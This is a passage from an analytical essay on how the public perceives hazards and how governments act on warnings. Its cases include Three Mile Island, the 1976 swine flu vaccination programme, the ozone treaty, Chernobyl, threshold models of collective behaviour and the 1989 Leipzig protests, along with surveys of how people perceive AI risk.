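| Controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.32 |
| Old | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 2.01 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.84 |
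| Fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.16 |

A hazard's dread score combines its ratings on nine scales, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Nuclear power scored 5.97 for catastrophe, where the average was 3.19 and the standard deviation 1.13, so its rating was 2.46 standard deviations above average. Multiplying 2.46 by the catastrophe scale's loading on dread, 0.85, gives a contribution of about 2.09. The contributions from all nine scales add up to 9.64. Dividing this by 3.31, the sum of the squared loadings, gives nuclear power a dread score of about 2.9.

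The same calculation gives X-rays a dread score of about -0.2, close to average. The two hazards score much closer together on the unknown dimension, at roughly 0.8 for nuclear power and 1.1 for X-rays. The average score on each dimension is zero, so people in 2013 saw both as somewhat less familiar than the average hazard, but only nuclear power as more dreadful. They gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and X-rays 20.

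These positions depend on which hazards are on the list. A hazard's score shows how it compares with the other 29, so adding several new and catastrophic technologies would make nuclear power look less extreme. Positions also change over time. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions in 1978 but had fallen to tenth on the unknown dimension by 2013.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

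Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, estimated that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the release.

Two days after the accident, the state governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave. This advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. In Chicago in 1959, by contrast, hardly anyone tried to take shelter when the air-raid sirens sounded. The people near Three Mile Island had several days to decide, and many could stay with relatives. They had also heard conflicting accounts from the plant's owner and the authorities. *The China Syndrome*, a film about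 a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

According to one report, a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and release radioactive material. Officials later realised there was too little oxygen in the reactor vessel for an explosion. Calling the evacuation an over-response seems harsh, however, because a few days away from home was a small burden for most families and the regulators themselves had been unsure whether the reactor would explode.

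After the accident, regulators demanded better operator training and emergency plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, and the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors. Kasperson and colleagues blame the accident for financially ruining the plant's owner, increasing public opposition and reducing the operation of reactors worldwide. The industry was already in decline, though the accident probably made a recovery harder. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it happened, as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

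### Why a small accident can matter so much

Analysts had often treated the social cost of an accident as a function of the number of deaths raised to some power, α. If α is 1, a crash that kills 100 people matters as much as 100 crashes that each kill one. If α is 2, it matters 100 times as much as those 100 crashes combined. The formula doesn't work for Three Mile Island, where nobody died, because it gives a cost of zero for any positive α.

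Slovic and colleagues suggested that people also treat an accident as information about what may happen next, and called this its signal value. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. A bus that skids on ice reveals little, since everyone knows ice is slippery. But if a new car model crashes because of badly designed steering, every other owner has reason to worry. The women expected more grief from accidents that killed more people, but their worry and the effort they thought society should put into preventing a repeat depended on how informative the accident was, not on the death toll.

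The researchers then asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. This rating, called signal value, correlated with both dread (0.58) and the unknown dimension (0.71). Because the two dimensions are uncorrelated, their squared correlations add up (0.34 + 0.50 = 0.84), so together they accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in signal value. An accident seems most likely to serve as a warning when people both dread the technology and think that nobody fully understands it.

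Signal value also correlated at 0.94 with how serious the students thought an accident would be. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had told the students to assume equal deaths and damage, which left few reasons other than the warning it gave for one accident to seem worse than another. Three Mile Island is not an independent test of the idea either, since the accident helped to inspire it. The 1978 study is better evidence in one respect, because it found nuclear power to be both dreaded and unfamiliar before the accident.

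### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues tried to describe how news of an accident reaches people and what they do with it, which ratings of a hazard do not show. They used an analogy from communications engineering. An event sends out signals, and scientists, journalists, public agencies, campaigners and friends receive them, pass on only some, and add their own interpretation. In the analogy, each of these people or groups is an "amplification station", although a station can also weaken a signal.

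They expected concern to grow when people hear a lot about a danger, when experts disagree, when reports are dramatic and when the subject already evokes strong images, as nuclear power evoked mushroom clouds. Three Mile Island fits all four conditions. Reassuring news may not undo the effect, because it is harder to calm people than to frighten them. In an experiment by Jagiello and Hills (2018), initially balanced information became more negative as people passed it along a chain, especially when the subject was one people dreaded.

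The filtering can start with the experts. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about chemicals in them. The agency knew that people also breathed in significant amounts from leaded petrol, but the public heard mainly about tainted food and water.

People's reactions then have consequences of their own, which spread more widely. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, whoever had made it, fell by more than a quarter. Reactions can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

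Society can also play down a serious danger. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include smoking, driving without seat belts and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon has no operator to blame, and it kills people one at a time. The public showed little interest in it, although it causes lung cancer and nobody can see or smell it, so a danger does not become frightening just because people cannot perceive it.

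The authors called their work an initial framework and left open whether it could ever predict particular reactions. It is easier to use once an analyst knows how the public reacted and can look for stations that strengthened or weakened the signal. The authors also denied that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. But to say that society amplified a risk, an analyst needs something to compare the reaction with, and in practice the authors used experts' estimates.

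### How well the findings have held up

The 1978 study had few participants, drawn from a group its researchers called generally liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber's sample was more varied but no larger. They still found much the same ranking of risks, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, and two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation.

Other results did not replicate. In 1978 people had wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two halves of the sample. By 2013 these had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to be statistically significant. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average thought the current level of risk was about acceptable. Poorly understood hazards also tended to get lower risk scores than well-understood ones, perhaps because the list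 included several familiar causes of death. People will not necessarily rate a new and poorly understood danger as very risky.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on nine scales, which predicted about 82 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk. One dimension, close to the original idea of dread, accounted for most of this. The second explained only slightly more than the third or fourth, and it did not match the old "unknown" dimension well. Dread therefore looks like a solid finding, but the unknown dimension may partly reflect which hazards the early researchers chose.

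Averaging people's answers is a more serious problem. Almost everyone dreads nuclear power more than bicycles and also thinks it is riskier, which is enough to produce a strong correlation across hazards even if the people who dread nuclear power most are not the ones who think it riskiest. When Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 95 people one hazard at a time, the correlation between dread and perceived risk reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. They argued that careless answers and different uses of the scales make individual data noisy, and that no correlation can appear where everybody agrees. They also pointed to a survey of 367 people, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers, that found many of the same relationships for nuclear power. The theory probably describes individuals too, but much less accurately than it describes groups.

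The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychologists had neglected the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas suggested that arguments about risk were really about who should make decisions and who should bear the hazards. Slovic and colleagues answered that understanding how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it cannot settle every question. The critics could have pointed to the Active Club, a business and professional group that ranked nuclear power eighth for risk, while League members and students ranked it first. The nine scales can describe this disagreement about the same reactors but cannot explain how it arose.

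The studies also measured opinions, not behaviour. Hussain and colleagues cite reviews that link risk perception to healthier habits, acceptance of new technologies and adaptation to climate change. These are mostly things people can do or decide for themselves. Getting a government to pass a law or build up an emergency service also requires organisation and political opportunity, which the questionnaires did not ask about.

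### AI on the same scales

AI was one of the 1,004 risks in Hussain and colleagues' survey, but a single rating for "artificial intelligence" is hard to interpret because one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a system that has escaped human control. People would probably see loss of control as involuntary, catastrophic and new, as they saw nuclear power in the 1970s. They would probably rate a chatbot they use every day more like a household appliance.

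Some researchers avoid this problem by asking about a single application. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies Slovic's approach to self-driving vehicles, for example. Others ask people to rate many short scenarios and plot the average answers, a method that *Mapping acceptance* compares with Slovic's maps. Surveys that used this method to study AI found that risks count for about half as much as benefits in the public's overall opinion, and about a third as much in experts' opinions. People may therefore keep supporting a technology they find useful even if they think it is dangerous.

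Averages can mislead here too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national Pew Research Center survey to sort American adults into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, and compares how the groups view road safety. In American survey experiments, conservatives have seen AI as riskier than liberals have, although the left has usually led the opposition to nuclear power. This reversal is hard to explain by the technologies' characteristics alone, which gives some support to Douglas and Wildavsky.

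*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that dread does not reliably mobilise people. In message tests with 1,063 respondents, AI's risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while the risk that AI could wipe out humanity did worst in every demographic group. A 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich suggests that warnings about catastrophe do not distract people from AI's present harms. Such warnings may be harder to act on. The availability heuristic may make the larger danger seem less real, because most people know someone who has lost a job but nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.

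## Acting on warnings: swine flu, the ozone layer and Chernobyl, 1974–1987

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up problems they have ignored for years. As The Option Space summarises his explanation, people must recognise a problem at the same time as experts have a workable solution and the politics favour action. Kingdon called the short period when this happens a policy window. Someone also has to use it, often what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, a person who has promoted the solution for years and now attaches it to a current problem.

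Another American political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied the events that open these windows. In the 1990s he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. Birkland found that disasters changed policy more when organised experts were ready to press for change. In the United States, for example, a community of seismologists and engineers pressed for action on earthquakes, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes.

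### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections, and one died. Most of the flu cases involved an ordinary strain, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a different virus in the dead man and three others. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Since the 1920s it had apparently lived mainly in pigs, so few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected, but investigators found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world.

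In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the government's response at the request of a later health secretary. The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not tell one another their figures. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered.

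Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called for a "go or no go" decision. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they had about two weeks to secure their supply. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, but Sencer treated making it and giving it to 213 million people as a single decision. His staff thought stockpiling the vaccine would be useless, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

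The warning became more alarming as officials passed it upwards. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Yet some advisers may have put the chance of a pandemic at 2 per cent, and the chance that it would be as severe as 1918 at another 2 per cent, for a combined chance of 1 in 2,500. Mathews later explained that any probability above zero was enough to justify acting, since no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had seemed too small to spend money on. President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided 135 million dollars.

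All of Kingdon's conditions held. Officials had a problem and a vaccine, and doing nothing in an election year looked politically impossible. Several advisers also hoped to show the country what preventive medicine could do. The Fort Dix outbreak was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition because it had caused only one known death, but the memory of 1918 made it frightening.

### Forty million vaccinations

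The programme stalled over the summer because the manufacturers wanted the government to protect them from lawsuits. In August an unknown illness killed several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Investigators ruled out flu within days, but the scare pushed Congress into passing a law that gave the manufacturers that protection. The illness, now called Legionnaires' disease, had served as a focusing event for swine flu, though the two were unrelated.

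Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official then pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have explained this to journalists beforehand.

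In November doctors in Minnesota began reporting vaccinated patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, and the pandemic had not come.

A national search found 1,098 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) puts the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or fewer than 400 extra cases among 40 million people. The CDC's advisers had estimated the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths. In a real pandemic, hardly anyone would have considered this a reason to stop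 vaccinating.

### Was it right to act?

Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfidence in theories based on thin evidence, the advisers' existing agendas, and the zeal of health professionals to make their political superiors do the right thing. Officials also committed to more than they needed to and did not plan for changing course. They asked too few questions about the science and the practicalities, and they neglected the press and their own long-term credibility. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred producing the vaccine but starting mass vaccination only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

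Sencer, who lost his job over the affair, and Millar, who ran the programme, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the programme cost very little compared with a pandemic. They also point out that the 1918 virus caused an outbreak at an army camp in the spring but did not spread widely until late summer, so a few quiet months were weak evidence that the danger had passed. They still say that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate.

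Buying the vaccine was probably sensible even if the chance of a pandemic was only a few per cent. Vaccinating healthy people in October, eight months after Fort Dix and with no sign of the virus spreading, is much harder to justify. The case for waiting depends on how quickly the states could have vaccinated people after a second outbreak. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months, but nobody tested this, and the officials had an interest in saying so.

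### The ozone layer before the hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Radiation there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is not used up in the process, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

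American consumers reacted before their government did. In 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Federal agencies then began to phase out most CFC aerosols. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, warned of heavy costs to the economy and asked for a delay of two or three years for research. But it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

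The danger then seemed to recede. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. However, the United States and its allies secured a resolution to reopen negotiations, aiming for a binding agreement in 1987. According to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic.

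British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. Springtime ozone above their station had fallen about 40 per cent since the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

Governments therefore had a theory of the danger, a framework treaty and a deadline for negotiating controls before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew about the ozone hole. But they had not agreed on any cuts, and the largest manufacturer still opposed further regulation.

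### What the hole changed

Popular accounts often treat the ozone hole as the main reason for the treaty, but the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, remembered the talks differently. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says world leaders acted quickly after the discovery, though it adds that they could do so only because of the Vienna resolution. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the Senate that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly. Their models had not predicted it, it might have had natural causes, and measurements elsewhere had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone.

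Maxwell and Briscoe offer a way to reconcile these accounts by calling the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one, because the image of a hole in the sky attracted attention that a gradual decline in ozone could not. This seems plausible, but it shows how loosely Birkland's definition fits slow dangers. The sudden event was the publication of a scientific paper, since the ozone had been thinning for years over a continent where almost nobody lived.

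Resistance to CFC controls continued after the ozone hole was discovered. Benedick recalled that company executives served on European delegations, and the American team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the scientists who were measuring ozone losses in Antarctica. In a 2001 address, Benedick said the American chemical manufacturers' association had paid for the work instead, because it wanted an answer either way so that companies could plan.

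In September 1987 dozens of countries agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, with a 50 per cent cut planned by the end of the century. Proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came only in March 1988, when an international scientific panel also reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

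### Were the substitutes ready?

The Option Space argues that the treaty succeeded partly because DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, but this is only partly true. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits, but said that alternatives would take roughly five years to introduce in volume, and then only if the market or regulation provided an incentive. If DuPont wanted a slow transition, it had reason to give a long estimate. But substitutes for the main uses were still not ready in 1988, when company officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

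DuPont had a head start on substitutes for CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company had spent some 70 million dollars on them in the late 1970s and revived the work in 1986. It knew which chemicals were promising, but they would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Few customers would switch voluntarily, but a treaty would create a market. Ordinary CFCs had become barely profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the prospect of better margins, along with the threat of stricter American rules, explains DuPont's change of position better than the science does.

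The substitutes were therefore developed enough in 1987 to weaken the industry's opposition, but the treaty did much to bring them to market. Some industries found their own alternatives instead of waiting for DuPont. Electronics firms, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation levels. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish officials pressed for an explanation, and then insisted that the situation was under control. It did not give a full account until late August, at a meeting with the UN's nuclear agency,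 the IAEA.

The silence did harm because some of the fallout was most dangerous in the first weeks. Radioactive iodine reaches children through milk, as strontium-90 from the bomb tests did, but it collects in the thyroid gland and half of it decays in about eight days. A prompt warning to avoid fresh milk therefore prevents much of the exposure. Thousands of people who were children in the affected areas later developed thyroid cancer, many of them because they drank contaminated milk.

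Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments concluded two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose fallout could cross a border, and the other makes it easier to request and provide emergency help. Kingdon's three conditions were all present. It was obvious that no treaty had obliged Moscow to warn Sweden. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which gave its lawyers a starting point. The Soviet Union was an IAEA member, and its new policy of openness, *glasnost*, made concealment more embarrassing.

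Chernobyl also fits Birkland's definition much better than the ozone hole or Fort Dix. It was sudden and did obvious harm, and foreign governments learned of it at almost the same time as their citizens. But the two conventions did not require any country to close or improve a reactor, and a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994. Governments can probably agree on a duty to warn one another much faster than on rules that cost their industries money.

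### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space used Chernobyl, the ozone layer and other cases to identify five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests align, and a solution is ready. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, harmed no other country and led to no treaty.

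In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

| Condition | Ozone layer, 1987 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
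| Clear attribution | Not until 1988 | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-border harm | Predicted | Yes, across much of Europe | Very little |
| Political alignment | Enough for a compromise | Yes, on warning and assistance | No, on binding safety rules |
| Ready solution | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Result | Binding limits | Two binding conventions | Non-binding plan |

Fukushima fits the pattern reasonably well. The wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific, and governments disagreed about stricter rules. When Switzerland later proposed a binding requirement to upgrade older reactors, the United States and Russia opposed it, and governments settled for a declaration. But a simpler explanation for part of the difference is that governments had already filled the most obvious gap in the law after Chernobyl, which left less for a quick treaty to fix after Fukushima.

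Counting only treaties also misses Germany's large response to Fukushima. Within months of the accident, Germany permanently closed eight reactors and decided to phase out the rest, although the accident had done Germans no physical harm. The five conditions were never meant to explain a decision that one government could take alone.

### What a handful of cases can prove

Governments signed the ozone treaty six months before scientists had proof of the cause, which shows that agreement does not require clear attribution. The Option Space expects the difficulty of establishing what caused an AI incident to be a serious obstacle to agreement. It may well be, but governments could still agree if they already take the underlying theory seriously. A warning shot is not strictly necessary either, since governments negotiated the Antarctic and outer space treaties before any major disaster.

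It is much harder to show that the five conditions are enough to produce an agreement, or how much each one matters. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and The Option Space has only four main cases. It chose them partly because they are well documented and often come up in discussions of AI, so they share the weakness of Meyer's prominent cases, although they include failures as well as successes.

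Hindsight makes the conditions look more precise than they are. An analyst who knows that a treaty succeeded can usually find that political interests were aligned, and can count DuPont's unfinished substitutes as "ready" or not. The Option Space says that its conditions overlap and calls them a rough map, not a predictive model. A proper test would require judging the conditions before the outcome was known.

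The swine flu programme shows a different limitation, since conditions that make action easier do not make a warning more likely to be true. The CDC was capable, could order a vaccine and had a president willing to pay for it. These advantages helped the government act quickly against a pandemic that never came.

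## Why mobilisation is sudden and hard to predict: threshold models and the year 2000 problem, 1978–2000

Kingdon and Birkland explained when governments take up a problem, but governments also respond to public pressure, which can build within weeks after years of apparent indifference. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the American sociologist Mark Granovetter, showed that pressure can build this suddenly even when nobody changes their mind.

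Granovetter studied choices between two options, such as striking or going to work, where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people have already chosen each one. An employer can sack a lone striker but would struggle to sack the whole workforce. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if nobody else has, and some people will never act.

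### How one person can stop a riot

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. There are then two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a journalist would probably describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

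If r is the share of people acting now, the share acting at the next step is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join at that level has already joined. If nobody is acting at the start, it stops at the lowest r for which F(r) = r.

The average threshold is a poor guide to where that point lies. The table applies the rule to two large populations. In both, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent, but they vary more in one population than in the other.

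| Step | Share acting if the standard deviation is 10 | Share acting if the standard deviation is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 92% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 100% |

The more varied population has more people willing to start, enough to bring in everyone else. Growth looks modest for the first four steps and then becomes very rapid. Granovetter found that when the standard deviation of people's thresholds rises past about 12.2, the number who end up acting jumps from about 6 in 100 to nearly everyone.

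A poll that reported only average opinion would miss the difference between these populations and could even be misleading. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person did, so nobody starts. People in Granovetter's original crowd are much less eager on average, yet all of them riot. Pollsters could ask people about their thresholds instead, but many would not know them, and their thresholds might change once the police arrived.

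Chance also affects how large a riot becomes. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. He calculated a 37 per cent chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start a riot, and a 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, while others in the same city could produce a large riot.

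### Hidden opposition and the revolutions of 1989

Thresholds are especially hard to observe where people risk punishment for saying what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) based a theory of revolution on preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private one. People weigh the rewards and punishments attached to a public position against the discomfort of lying. Those who hate the government most find lying hardest, so they join the opposition first, and each person who joins makes it a little safer for the next. While few people have spoken out, the government looks secure even to its opponents, because they can't see how many others privately agree with them.

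Iran was one of Kuran's main examples. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah went into exile, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, said publicly that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

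Communist governments began to fall across Eastern Europe within months of Kuran's article. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989, Hungary opened its border to the West, and by the end of the year the ruling parties of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania had lost their hold on power. Kuran (1991) argued in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans had misled one another and themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

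At Kuran's request, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share may have been higher, since people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

After a revolution, people who had kept quiet describe their grievances openly, and former supporters of the old government have good reason to claim they always opposed it. This gives historians plenty of material to explain why the government had to fall. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions look inevitable in hindsight, although the same grievances may have existed for decades without causing one. Hidden doubts can also build up inside an organisation, so public warnings by AI company staff, like those in 2026, might encourage colleagues who had hidden similar worries to speak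 up.

### Mondays in Leipzig

Leipzig, East Germany's second largest city, had a demonstration every week, so researchers could track the protest's growth. About 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on Monday 4 September 1989, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The German journal APuZ (2019) puts the crowd on 9 October at 70,000. By 6 November more than 300,000 people were on the streets, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later. There had been no mass demonstrations in East Germany since 1953, when the authorities violently put down a revolt by half a million people.

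The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In Granovetter's riot, people join because there is safety in numbers. Lohmann also treated the size of each crowd as information. When more people come than expected, everyone at home learns that the government has more opponents than they had thought. The same turnout can disappoint if people expected more, and the movement may then collapse. People also learn a good deal from seeing neighbours with moderate views on the street, but little from seeing committed dissidents there.

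Each person's decision to go is harder to explain, since one more demonstrator in 70,000 hardly affects the outcome. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and found that many believed their own participation had made a difference. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), they concluded that people protest partly because they overestimate their influence.

In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded. She also showed that people might take part without overestimating anything. In her example, a revolt by ten people succeeds if at least three join. Each person gains 1 if the revolt succeeds and bears a private loss between 0 and 1 if they join. A person joins if that loss is smaller than the chance that their joining decides whether the revolt succeeds.

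Three outcomes are consistent with everyone behaving this way. Nobody joins, and the revolt has no chance of success; each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, and it has a chance of about 0.5 per cent; or each joins with a probability of about 28 per cent, and it has a chance of about 57 per cent. The ten people want the same things in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, reached a similar result with a model of revolutionaries who use violence to convince the public that opposition is widespread. In one outcome of that model a revolution may happen, and in another it certainly will not.

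Opp replied that researchers can learn far more about the protesters from survey data than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. But Lohmann's point about hindsight is hard to answer, because nobody asked the protesters in September 1989 what they thought they could achieve. Her own example does not settle the matter either, because ten people can easily decide a closely balanced outcome, and she accepts that theories of self-interest have trouble explaining crowds of hundreds of thousands.

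### When alarm feeds on itself

Fear of a new danger can spread much as opposition to a government does. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combined the theory of preference falsification with Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic. In what they call an availability cascade, an event gets people talking about a danger. Those who know little about it adopt what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As people talk more, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it even more.

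Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal in New York State, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste before selling the site to the local school board for a dollar. Houses and a school were then built there. In 1978 newspapers reported that chemicals were resurfacing, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, began going door to door to organise her neighbours. Kuran and Sunstein call people like her availability entrepreneurs, because they work to keep a danger in the public mind. Gibbs's group once took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

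The state health commissioner declared an emergency that August, and the state agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later discredited it, but by then President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress soon passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

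Kuran and Sunstein argue that this money could have saved more lives elsewhere, since follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But in 2011 state researchers reported that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were premature more often than expected. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their three detailed cases because they thought the public had overreacted, and they admit to using vivid examples to persuade their readers.

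A cascade can begin whether or not the danger is real, so how fast alarm spreads is poor evidence either way. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns that spread alarm can also draw attention to serious problems that people had ignored. The absence of alarm is equally uninformative. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009) that the availability heuristic can push people towards inaction when they remember no relevant event.

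### Can anyone forecast a protest?

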